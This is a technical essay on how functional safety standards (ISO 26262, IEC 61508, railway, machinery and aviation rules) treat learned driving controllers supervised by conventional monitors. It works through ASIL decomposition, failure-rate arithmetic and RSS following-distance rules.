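Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, traced these rules through an industrial design. A microprocessor read several sensors and switched on an electric motor. Switching the motor on at the wrong moment was an ASIL D hazard, and a false reading from any one sensor could cause it, so each sensor inherited ASIL D. The hazard analysis also showed that an unwanted start was dangerous only above a certain vehicle speed, so the engineers added a speed sensor and a small program that kept the motor off above that speed.

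This did not change any ASIL. Favaro and Piovesan stress that adding a safety mechanism does not by itself change the allocation, and that the reduction has to come from a decomposition with evidence of independence. They first considered splitting the software into a QM part and an ASIL D(D) part on the same microprocessor. The two parts would have shared an operating system, firmware, memory and the processor's arithmetic unit, which were too many connections to justify a claim of independence.

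They moved the speed check to a separate chip instead, a programmable gate array with its own clock and power supply. It cost about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. The chip received ASIL D(D), and the microprocessor and its original sensors dropped to QM. Because the chip ran no software, its developers did not have to follow Part 6 of the standard.

The conditions here are very favourable to the QM argument. The hazard depends on one number, a cheap sensor measures it, and cutting the power to the motor is safe at any speed. Hardly any of these conditions hold for a car that has to recognise a lorry and stop before reaching it.

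### The motorway car, from safety goal to network

The same steps give the following allocation for the motorway car, assuming that its two computers and their sensors are independent.

| Step or element | Requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | A wrong acceleration command must not make the car hit an object ahead | D |
| Initial safety requirement | No command may take effect that leaves the car unable to stop before the object | D |
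| Monitor | Check every proposal against the measured distance and speed, block it if the car could no longer stop, and brake | D(D) |
| Network | Propose only accelerations after which the car can still stop | QM(D) |
| Brakes and the switch that gives the monitor control | Carry out the monitor's command | D |

In principle, each of the two elements meets the initial requirement alone. If the network always slowed the car in time, the monitor would never have to act. If the network output a command to keep going when the car was 83 metres from the lorry, the monitor would brake and the car would stop. The brakes and the switch remain at ASIL D because the monitor depends on them and they have no duplicates.

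This allocation does not hold once steering is considered. Developers have to consider each initial safety requirement individually (5.4.2), and a separate requirement is that the car must not steer into the central barrier. The monitor does not check steering, so this requirement stays with the network, at ASIL D. Favaro and Piovesan explain that an element that implements several requirements takes the highest level among them. Because one network outputs both the acceleration and the steering angle, the whole network goes back to ASIL D. The developers could extend the monitor to steering or divide the network into two that cannot interfere with each other. The whole network can be developed under QM only if a monitor or some other measure covers every hazard it can cause.

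The requirement to show availability also matters more here than in the motor controller. Schildbach notes a tacit assumption in ISO 26262 that switching a function off makes it safe, which is true of the motor. If the monitor only disconnected the network at 83 metres, the car would roll on into the lorry. The monitor, its sensor and the brakes must keep working for the five seconds the car takes to stop.

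### What a QM part can be said to meet

The requirement in the network's row is odd. The network must meet an ASIL D requirement by itself, yet the rules allow a development process that produces no safety evidence that it does.

In *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, the consultant sakurai (2018) describes a control unit that must not send a certain "on" signal while the car is moving. The microcontroller has this requirement at QM(D), and a simple cut-off circuit has the same requirement at D(D). When a reader asked what the microcontroller's developers should do about the requirement, sakurai replied that QM means there is no safety requirement for systematic failures, so the software requirement disappears and only the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures remain.

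This advice is simple, but it fits badly with the clause. Under 5.4.7, developers "shall" allocate a safety requirement to the intended function, here the microcontroller's, and implement it at the decomposed level. A note explains that with QM(x) the company's quality management system can be sufficient to develop the element. So the requirement stays in the specification, but developers need less rigour in showing that the element fulfils it. Redundancy in this sense concerns what the engineers designed both elements to do, not how confident anyone may be that they do it. For the QM element, the standard sets no minimum for that confidence beyond ordinary good practice.

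That distinction works for conventional software. A programmer writes "no signal while moving" into the code, a colleague reviews it, and the finished program meets the requirement unless someone has made a mistake. The distinction is harder to apply to a neural network, because its developers know in advance that it will sometimes fail and cannot completely specify what counts as an object ahead. If "comply by itself" means that the element has no known way of violating the requirement, a perception network does not comply and the decomposition is invalid. If it means that the element is designed to meet the requirement and usually does, the network may comply, but so would almost any other element.

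Giving the whole requirement to the monitor avoids the difficulty, since nobody then has to claim that the network meets it. The monitor has to reach ASIL D in both cases, so the developers lose little by using the more candid description, only the formal appearance of two safeguards. That appearance was already weak. The same reader noted in a later question that in a split with a QM part, only the monitor detects a fault and brings about the safe state, whereas in a split into two ASIL A parts, both elements do. In reply, sakurai wrote that the standard never requires a redundant architecture.

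Under either description, the network's quality still affects how safe the car is. Let f be the number of dangerous situations that the network creates per hour, and c the monitor's coverage, the share of those situations that it detects and averts. The rate of dangerous situations that get past the monitor is

r = f · (1 − c)

Suppose the network creates one dangerous situation in 100 hours, and the car should let through no more than one in 100 million hours, the rate ASIL D sets for random hardware failures. The monitor may then miss one dangerous situation in a million. If the network creates only one in 10,000 hours, the monitor may miss one in 10,000, which is a far easier target. Neither QM(D) for the network nor D(D) for the monitor fixes f or c. The network's error rate would be irrelevant to safety only if the monitor had complete coverage, which is what the five premises together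 assume.

### How developers misuse decomposition

Complaints about misuse of ASIL decomposition are nearly as old as the standard. David Ward and Steve Crozier argued in 2012 that "requirements decomposition" would be the better name, since developers split a requirement and the lower ASIL is only a consequence. The usual name suggests that they divide the level itself. In a passage that sakurai (2020) reproduces in *Article #299*, Ward and Crozier say they were often asked how to decompose an ASIL D safety goal into ASIL B elements. They reply that it is not valid to assemble an element from lower-rated parts like building blocks without considering whether the parts and their requirements are redundant and independent. The same question is typical in Japan, according to sakurai.

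Their example of a wrong split is a hypothetical car with electronically controlled steering on all four wheels. The initial requirement, at ASIL D, is that a failure of the wheel actuators must not leave the car without directional control. The faulty decomposition assigns front-wheel directional control to one element at C(D) and rear-wheel directional control to another at A(D). The levels add up correctly, but the rear element does not meet the initial requirement on its own, because the rear wheels cannot keep the car on the road if the front wheels jam at full left lock. Sakurai (2020) adds in *Article #303* that the two elements are not independent either, because both take their commands from the same control unit.

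A monitor and a network can fail in the same way. If the network handles only obstacles beyond 80 metres and the monitor handles only closer ones, neither meets the requirement alone, because a car at 30 metres per second needs 81 metres to stop.

The same article corrects an error of arithmetic. Some engineers multiply the failure rates of two redundant parts and present the product as the failure rate of the pair. For two parts that each fail once in a million hours, that gives 10⁻¹², but in units of "per hour squared", which is not a rate. The product also has to include the time T over which the faults can accumulate:

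λ = λ₁ · λ₂ · T

With a lifetime of 10,000 hours, the result is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten thousand times as large. Even the corrected formula covers only random hardware failures in independent parts, whereas decomposition mainly concerns systematic failures.

D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in drafting the standard, report in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that companies were applying the method in ways not fully consistent with its intent, including a "modified" ASIL algebra. They suggest two commercial reasons. Carmakers have to divide a system into pieces that they can specify to suppliers, and designers like to build up from components that already have an ASIL. Both pressures are strong in automated driving, where a manufacturer may buy the chip, the perception software and the monitor from different companies. Two perception modules sold as "ASIL B" do not make an ASIL D system until somebody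 has shown that they are redundant and independent in that car.

Favaro and Piovesan add that decomposition is never compulsory, sometimes impossible and often not worthwhile, because proving independence can take more work than the lower ASIL saves. They found this especially true of decomposition within software, which many engineers expect to be the easy option.

Despite this, developers of learned components still turn to decomposition. Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply it to the whole chain from cameras, radar and lidar to the software that decides what the car does. They also propose extending the analysis of dependent failures to the technological shortcomings covered by SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448). This is needed because two elements that share no hardware or code may both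 fail to detect the same lorry in fog. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) still treats decomposition as a critical concept for transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and cites work in which the vehicle checks the independence and diversity of its redundant subsystems at runtime.

### The third edition

The rules on decomposition are open for revision along with the rest of the standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), the second working draft of Part 9, closed for comment on 3 March 2026. The draft's scope still lists decomposition, coexistence, dependent failures and safety analyses, but it does not show whether the drafters have changed the permitted splits or clarified what a QM(D) element must meet.

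HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by the British engineering consultancy, expected publication at the end of 2027. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from a training and consulting firm, expects a formal draft in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Omnex also lists gaps that the committees need to address, including machine learning validation and runtime assurance (checking risk while the vehicle is driving). A monitor is a form of runtime assurance, so new rules on runtime assurance could directly affect the QM argument, but Omnex's list is weak evidence of what ISO will adopt.

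A change to the concept of the item could matter just as much. HORIBA MIRA notes that the standard was written with separate systems such as braking and steering in mind, and asks what the item is in a vehicle whose functions share central computers. The draft of Part 3 has a new title, "Product development at the item level", according to the German standards body DIN. Whether the monitor can affect the hazard rating at all depends on whether it counts as part of the network's item, and there is no obvious boundary when both run on one computer.

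## The same move under SIL standards and in trains, machines and aircraft

Under IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, engineers begin the hazard analysis only after defining the equipment under control, such as a chemical tank, a ship or a car, and the control system that runs it in normal operation. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains that this equipment never includes the safety systems, because engineers add those only after assessing the hazards. A learned component can therefore belong to the ordinary control system while a separate safety function carries the SIL. IEC 61508 has no QM label, but the result is the same because the control system counts as not safety-related and engineers do not have to develop it to a SIL.

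### Conditions for an unrated control system

Clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1 attaches four conditions to this status, which Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* summarises. The developers must:

1. assume that the control system fails dangerously more often than once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour);
2. demonstrate that it achieves the rate they have assumed;
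3. determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
4. keep it separate and independent from every safety-related system.

The limit of 10⁻⁵ is the upper end of the failure-rate range for SIL 1. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate is claiming the performance of a safety function and has to do the work that the corresponding SIL requires.

ISO 26262 has no counterpart to the demonstration in the second condition, since it requires no failure rate for a QM element. For conventional equipment, engineers can often take the rate from operating experience or an industry database. A newly trained network has neither, so its developers have to test it. If they observe no dangerous failure, they need about 3/λ hours of representative operation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ. That is 300,000 hours for a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but only 300 hours for a rate of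 10⁻². Developers can avoid most of this testing by assuming a high failure rate for the network, provided that the monitor supplies the remaining risk reduction. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that the tests also have to be repeated after every retraining.

The third condition is easier to meet than it looks because the network's outputs have known ranges. Nobody can list all the ways the network might misread an image, but engineers can treat every possible combination of acceleration and steering as a failure mode and design the monitor for the worst one.

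For the fourth, Morikawa and Matsubara refer to clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 2 and call for a failure mode and effects analysis of the whole system, in which engineers trace what happens when each part fails. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, also recommend monitors to reduce how much a learned component must be trusted. They warn developers not to assume that failures are independent, and advise them to base estimates of the correlation on experimental data where possible.

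Some control systems cannot use this route. Lundteigen notes that functional safety covers control functions on which safety depends continuously during normal operation, as in many machines and in railway signalling. The same applies to a car's steering unless a separate function can detect and override a wrong steering command in time.

### From the claimed rate to the monitor's SIL

The limit on the claim has a direct effect on the monitor. Suppose a learned controller drives a dumper truck in a quarry, and the operator can tolerate one dangerous event in 20 million hours (5 · 10⁻⁸ per hour). If the monitor has to act less than once a year, the standard measures it by its probability of failure on demand, p. With f dangerous failures of the controller per hour, the rate of dangerous events is

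r = f · p

If the developers claim the lowest failure rate allowed for the controller, 10⁻⁵ per hour, the monitor may fail in at most one of 200 demands, which puts it in the SIL 2 range. Without the limit, they could claim 10⁻⁶ for the controller and use a SIL 1 monitor. The vehicle would then depend on two systems, and nobody would have developed the better one, the controller, to any safety standard.

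| Assumed dangerous failures of the controller per hour | Demands on the monitor per year | Limit for the monitor | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 | 1 failure in 200 demands | 2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 | 1 failure in 2,000 demands | 3 |
| 10⁻² | 88 | 5 · 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | 3 |

The last row needs a different calculation. If the controller creates a dangerous situation every 100 hours, one will soon occur after the monitor fails unnoticed, so the accident rate is roughly the monitor's failure rate. The monitor's SIL therefore stops rising, however bad the controller becomes.

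The monitor's coverage has to keep rising, though. If dangerous situations arise at a rate of 10⁻² per hour, the monitor may miss only one in 200,000. If its hardware never failed but its logic missed one in 1,000, the truck would have a dangerous event every 100,000 hours, 200 times the tolerable rate. A SIL 3 certificate based on hardware failure rates would not reveal this.

Process engineers apply a similar limit in layers of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a triggering event by the probability that each safeguard fails. In Lundteigen's account, they can assign the ordinary control system a failure probability no lower than 0.1, and they cannot count it as a safeguard if it caused the event. The learned controller's braking can therefore reduce the calculated risk from a boulder on the quarry road by a factor of ten at most. It cannot reduce the calculated risk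 at all if the event is the controller steering the truck towards the edge.

### Trains

Railways have separated driving from protection in this way for decades. Automatic train operation accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. Automatic train protection uses the train's permitted distance and speed to calculate continuously whether the train can still brake in time, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds the limit. In the European Train Control System, the on-board protection equipment must reach SIL 4, while the automatic driving function under it needs no SIL. Lundteigen observes that many signalling functions are at SIL 4 because railways have few other systems that could share the risk reduction.

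The European railway standards call the level below SIL 1 "basic integrity", formerly "SIL 0". It covers functions unrelated to safety and safety-related functions that may fail dangerously more often than once in 100,000 hours, the same threshold as in IEC 61508. Basic integrity is the nearest railway equivalent of QM, but it requires somewhat more, because EN 50716, the 2023 railway software standard, lists recommended methods for it in a separate column.

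A learned driving function would fit well into this arrangement. The protection system would brake if the function commanded full power before a curve. If the function learned a poor braking technique, the train would be late or miss its stopping point, and a separate interlock would keep the doors shut if the train stopped away from the platform. The protection system can work without a camera because a railway is an unusually closed environment, where engineers know the speed limits and gradients in advance and trackside equipment detects other trains.

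Train protection cannot detect a person, a fallen tree or a car on the track, except where a level crossing has its own detector. Drivers watch for such obstacles, and driverless metros mostly keep them out with tunnels, fences and platform screen doors. On an open line without a driver, a learned obstacle detector would have to take over the lookout. If it missed someone, the SIL 4 protection system would still work as designed and let the train continue at line speed. Because the protection system does not cover this hazard, its SIL does not justify a lower SIL for the detector.

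The railway would need a second obstacle detector as a monitor, and the long braking distance of trains makes that difficult. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 450 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, against 81 metres for the motorway car. At 450 metres, a simple distance sensor can hardly tell a person beside the track from one on it. Developers can leave a learned detector at basic integrity as long as it only assists an attentive driver, but it becomes the safety function once there is no driver in the cab.

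### Machinery and off-road vehicles

A driverless forklift in a warehouse comes much closer to the ideal case. Its navigation software, which may be learned, plans the route, and a safety-rated laser scanner stops the truck when anything enters a protective zone in front of it. A truck travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared stops within 2 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. The scanner does not have to tell people from objects, because stopping for a pallet only delays the truck. A stationary forklift is also normally safe, unlike a stationary car in a motorway lane.

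ISO 13849, one of the two main functional safety standards for machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires level d for detecting people. The truck's navigation software needs no performance level if the scanner and brakes control the hazard without it.

ISO 13849 also defines standard structures called categories. Morikawa and Matsubara cite Category 2 in support of monitoring a learned component. In this category, a single channel performs the safety function, and test equipment checks it at intervals and brings the machine to a safe state if it finds a fault. The parallel is limited because the developers of the tested channel, which performs the safety function, still have to meet the requirements of the performance level. The tests only compensate for the lack of a second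 channel, so a learned person detector in a Category 2 structure would not drop to QM.

The tests would not reveal a learned detector's typical errors either. Test equipment can feed a known pattern into a camera's processor and compare the answer with the expected one, which exposes a dead pixel row or a crashed program. It cannot check whether the detector has recognised the person in front of the machine now, because nobody has supplied the right answer for that image. The forklift's arrangement, which keeps the learned software outside the safety function, is therefore the better model for learned controllers.

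This arrangement is harder to use outdoors. A laser scanner on a tractor detects tall crops as obstacles, and dust or rain can trigger it on a building site. A machine that stops for every object will do little work, so manufacturers have a reason to use a learned detector that distinguishes people from crops. Stopping the machine then depends on the learned detector, which puts it in the same position as the train's obstacle detector. ISO 25119 covers control systems in agricultural machinery and ISO 19014 covers those in earth-moving machinery, but Morikawa and Matsubara found in 2020 that neither covered the learning process.

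EU law makes nearly the same distinction. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, adopted to apply from 20 January 2027, lists products that an independent body must assess even if the manufacturer has followed every harmonised standard. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A learned detector that stops a tractor for people can fall under this rule, but a learned route planner monitored by a conventional scanner does not, because the planner ensures no safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as technical ones, to choose the monitored design.

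It is less clear whether a network whose weights no longer change after delivery has "self-evolving behaviour". The term could be read narrowly, which would exempt most networks in today's machines, or broadly enough to include anything trained on data. The regulation also restricts learned controllers that perform no safety function. A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A monitor that enforces a boundary on the machine's position could help meet the first requirement. The regulation does not apply to ordinary road vehicles, which have their own approval rules.

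### Aircraft

The aviation version of the pattern is called run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, described it for unmanned aircraft in its 2017 standard F3269, which it extended to aircraft systems in general in 2021. It is essentially the Simplex architecture plus an input manager that checks the data the other parts rely on. F3269 calls the untrusted part, which may be a learned controller, the complex function, and the backup controller the recovery function.

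An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so the recovery function has to be able to fly. Suppose a fixed-wing drone heads straight for the edge of its permitted area at 20 metres per second, and the recovery function can bank it at 45 degrees. With gravity g, the radius of the turn is

R = v² / (g · tan 45°) = 20² / 9.81 ≈ 41 metres

If the aircraft needs half a second to begin the turn, it covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must switch at least 51 metres before the edge. A tailwind would increase this distance. The monitor needs only position, speed and a map, which conventional instruments can supply. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because the drone has to detect them first.

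Aviation engineers grade development by assurance level, from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under F3269, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function have the level required for the hazard, and the complex function can have a lower one. How much lower depends on the rules for the particular aircraft.

ARP4754, the guideline for developing civil aircraft systems, sets minimum development levels for two independent functions when only their combined failure would be catastrophic. Developers can assign level A to one and at least C to the other, or level B to both. They cannot pair A with E, the equivalent of splitting ASIL D into D(D) and QM(D). A learned function in such a pair therefore needs a substantial development process even when a level A monitor supervises it. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires tests at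 level C that execute every statement of the program. Almost any input runs through all of a network's code, so a network can easily meet this criterion with tests that reveal little about what it has learned. The minimum levels therefore require more work on the network, but that work may not find its errors.

### AI classes and the revision of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, offers little help to developers who want to put a network inside the safety function. Lundteigen reads it as not permitting AI there, for much the same reasons that networks fit badly into Part 6 of ISO 26262. Programmable controllers met similar objections in the 1980s, when many engineers preferred relays because they could inspect the wiring. The industry overcame those objections with restricted programming languages, certified libraries and strict development processes. These made software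 easier to check, but perception networks still lack an equivalent.

ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), has a broader scope. It covers AI inside safety functions, AI as a tool for developing them, and conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe (the monitor pattern).

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. These standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary confidence. They know of no adequate set of methods for Class III. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read in full may be Class I, whereas a large perception network is at best Class II.

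A separate scale describes how developers use the technology.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make automatic decisions | A learned detector that triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic tool that advises a technician |
| B1, B2 | Serves only during development; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automatic decisions | A tool that helps to write the monitor's code |
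| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller whose errors determine how often the monitor acts |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

Arguing for QM amounts to claiming that the monitor moves the network from level A1 to level D. Level C is the more accurate description of a network that drives, because the network's error rate still determines how much coverage the monitor needs.

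ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440. According to the scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will still cover conventional safety functions for systems that use AI, but it will set requirements where TR 5469 only described methods. BSI, the British standards body, says the document also gives specific details on machine learning and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

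The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists the edition as in development, but records that voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC notes that the changes to Part 2 include new requirements on common cause failures and diagnostic functions. Both could affect how developers justify a monitor.

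The draft scope of Part 1 published by BSI adopts the AI classes from TR 5469. The standard would apply to Class I software directly and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it would allow a SIL for the hardware that runs the software, but the scope includes no route for the software itself. A manufacturer that wants a learned safety function would therefore have to show that its network belongs in Class II and also use TS 22440. A learned controller outside the safety function avoids both requirements, provided that a conventional monitor can cover its hazards.

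## Checking behaviour against physical and traffic limits

A conventional monitor can cover a hazard only if engineers can write it as a condition that a simple program can evaluate. This is the first of the five premises behind the argument for QM. Some conditions need only the network's output. Others need the car's speed, its position in the lane, the movements of other road users or the meaning of a traffic signal, and they get harder to check in roughly that order.

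### From output limits to a driving envelope

The simplest check is a range limit. If the motorway car can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared and accelerate at no more than 3, a proposed acceleration of 40 is an error whatever is on the road. A rate limit compares successive outputs and rejects a steering angle that jumps from one side to the other within a tenth of a second. Both checks catch corrupted numbers and unstable outputs, but they don't catch the error when a network fails to detect a lorry and proposes to continue at a steady speed.

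A plausibility check against vehicle dynamics also uses the speed. In a steady turn, a car with wheelbase L and front wheels at a small angle δ (in radians) accelerates sideways at about v²δ/L. If the designers limit the sideways acceleration to a, the wheels may turn by at most

δ = a · L / v²

With a lateral acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the largest permitted steering angle is 4.8 degrees at 10 metres per second but about half a degree at 30. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation between speed and steering angle as one of five rules in a guard that corrects the final command of an already trained driving network.

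The steering limit prevents a skid, but the car can still leave its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, and at the permitted sideways acceleration it reaches the line in three quarters of a second. The monitor therefore also needs a lane envelope to protect the motorway car from the central barrier. It predicts where each command would take the car and rejects any that would take it over the edge of the lane. This check requires a map or a sensor that locates the lane. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists drivable area, speed limit, route and time to collision as grounds for a monitor to reject a learned planner's proposal.

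### Deriving the safe following distance

So far the motorway car's monitor has treated everything ahead as stationary. That is right for a broken-down lorry but too strict in moving traffic, where the vehicle ahead also needs some distance to stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically, and its basic rule is a minimum following distance that accounts for the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead.

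The rule covers a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating throughout its response time ρ and then brakes no harder than a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the motorway car is following another car, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car's response time is 0.5 seconds, its acceleration during that time is at most 2 m/s², and its braking afterwards is at least 4 m/s². The front car's braking is at most 8 m/s².

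| Distance | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car at its initial speed during the response time | v_r · ρ | 10 m |
| Extra distance because it accelerates | ½ · a · ρ² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from its new speed of 21 m/s | (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, to be subtracted | v_f² / (2 · b_max) | 25 m |

The minimum distance is the sum of the first three terms minus the fourth:

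d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres. A monitor that still enforced 40.4 metres would allow a crash at 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h) if both cars behaved as badly as assumed. If the designers put no limit on the front car's braking, they have to assume it can stop instantly, and the gap grows to 65.4 metres. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a related formula with the parameters of UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. It uses a response time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 7 for the front car, and adds a reserve for the gap at standstill.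 At 20 metres per second, the formula also gives about 40 metres.

The rule is short enough for outsiders to check, and they have found an error in its derivation and a gap in its scope. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected the error, a small one that an engineer at a parts supplier had spotted. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identified the gap. The formula compares where the two cars stop, so it misses collisions before that point if the rear car has better brakes. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, the formula permits a gap of zero, but the rear car would need 1.9 metres because it closes in during its response time and for a moment afterwards. The paper added a second formula for this case.

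### What a proof of the rule establishes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which follows the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must begin the "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than the assumed amount during the response time, and must then brake at the guaranteed minimum or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this response, so the episode ends without a collision. The same argument applies to every later episode in the journey.

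Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule again with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software that controls physical motion. Their proof rests on a condition that stays true throughout the drive. If x is each car's position, then

x_r + v_r² / (2 · b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f² / (2 · b_max)

In words, the point where the rear car could stop never lies beyond the point where the front car could stop. They also proved that any gap smaller than the distance allows a collision in the worst case. Their model leaves out tyre friction, requires the rear car's guaranteed braking to be weaker than the front car's maximum, and covers only movement along the lane. They left the rules for sideways movement to future research.

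Such a proof replaces an endless search through combinations of speed and acceleration, but it covers a mathematical model, so someone has to check whether real driving matches that model. Strauss and Mitsch derived monitors from their model that compare each observed step with what the model allows. In a simulation with a faulty controller, the monitor raised an alarm when the rear car kept accelerating after it should have started braking. A proper response at that moment would have prevented the crash.

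In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer add two monitors of this kind to a learning controller. One restricts it to actions that the proof covers, and the other checks that the vehicle moves as the model's equations predict. On ice the prediction would fail, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Their algorithm then lets the learning controller choose any action and rewards it for returning to conditions that the model describes. This would be unsuitable for a QM network, because the untrusted part would gain full control just as the situation became abnormal. A safety monitor therefore needs a fallback action for such situations.

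*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for settings where people work alongside robots, with a machine-checked theorem that the monitor never selects an action its safety policy forbids. The theorem rules out programming errors in the selection, but it doesn't establish that the policy keeps the worker safe.

### Assumptions about other road users

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a self-driving car that applies RSS will never cause an accident. Here, "cause" means only "be responsible for" under the RSS rules, and a car that has responded properly is not responsible for a crash.

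Koopman and colleagues list common and unusual ways in which the assumptions can fail. The front car may stop abruptly because a boulder has fallen in front of it, or slide backwards down an icy hill (RSS has a separate rule for cars that move towards each other). The rear car's brakes may be wet or overheated. Another car may cut in too close, or the front car may swerve and reveal a stationary one. In the example, if that stationary car is 40.4 metres ahead and the motorway car brakes at its guaranteed minimum rate after accelerating for half a second, it hits the stationary car at 14 metres per second (51 km/h). Under RSS, the follower may assume that the car in front keeps its own safe distance, so it is not responsible for the crash, even though its passengers are in it.

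Someone therefore has to decide what a driver may reasonably expect of others, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 gives a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users move. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine these assumptions. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no procedure for assessing conformity and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other.

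*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) followed the standard and took numerical limits with a measurable rate of occurrence from recorded traffic. This is a sensible way to choose them, but it makes the guarantee partly statistical. The proof is certain for road users who stay within the limits, and the remaining risk depends on how often someone exceeds them and what happens when they do.

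### Dangers that break no limit

The monitor can apply the distance rule only to objects that its sensors detect. If the range sensor does not register a lorry ahead, the monitor has no front vehicle to put into the formula and lets the car continue at full speed. The proof is still valid, because it covers only vehicles whose position and speed are available to the monitor.

RSS covers traffic lights, pedestrians and right of way, but it needs information about who has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one, RSS lets the car pass at normal speed, assuming the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the car's light is actually red but the monitor has read it as green, the same rule lets the car drive at normal speed towards a pedestrian who is about to cross. The car must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it can still stop, but if they step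 out later, the car hits them without having exceeded any limit on speed, steering or distance beforehand.

Gestures are even harder for a monitor to handle. If a police officer holds up a hand at a green light and the car drives on at a moderate speed in the middle of its lane, its motion looks normal. A monitor could detect the error only if it recognised the officer and interpreted the signal, and nobody can write a simple program for that.

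Some monitors do check meaning. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes one that compares the direction of a network's planned path with the navigation command, so it can flag a left turn when the route goes right. This is feasible because the navigation system supplies the correct direction. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) mentions others that check driving rules on a scene graph, a description of the objects in a scene and the relations between them. A rule such as "give way to the vehicle from the right" is easy to evaluate once the graph exists, but building the graph from camera images is difficult.

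The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues uses explicit rules to check for obstacles on the planned path, excessive speed, red lights, pedestrians and unstable steering. On Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual situations, it raised the success rate of a leading driving network by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. That is a considerable gain for a module without learned parts, but even in the best case nearly half of those collisions remained. The guard also relies on the network's own detections for much of its information, so it misses some of the same things the network does.

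*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a rule-based verifier and a recovery planner around existing driving networks. To separate the effects of the rules from those of perception, the researchers replaced the system's own estimate of the scene with the simulator's true data. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, and collisions fell from 0.145 to 0.110 per route. Perception was the main remaining bottleneck, but some collisions still occurred with perfect scene data.

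### Simple checkers and normal driving

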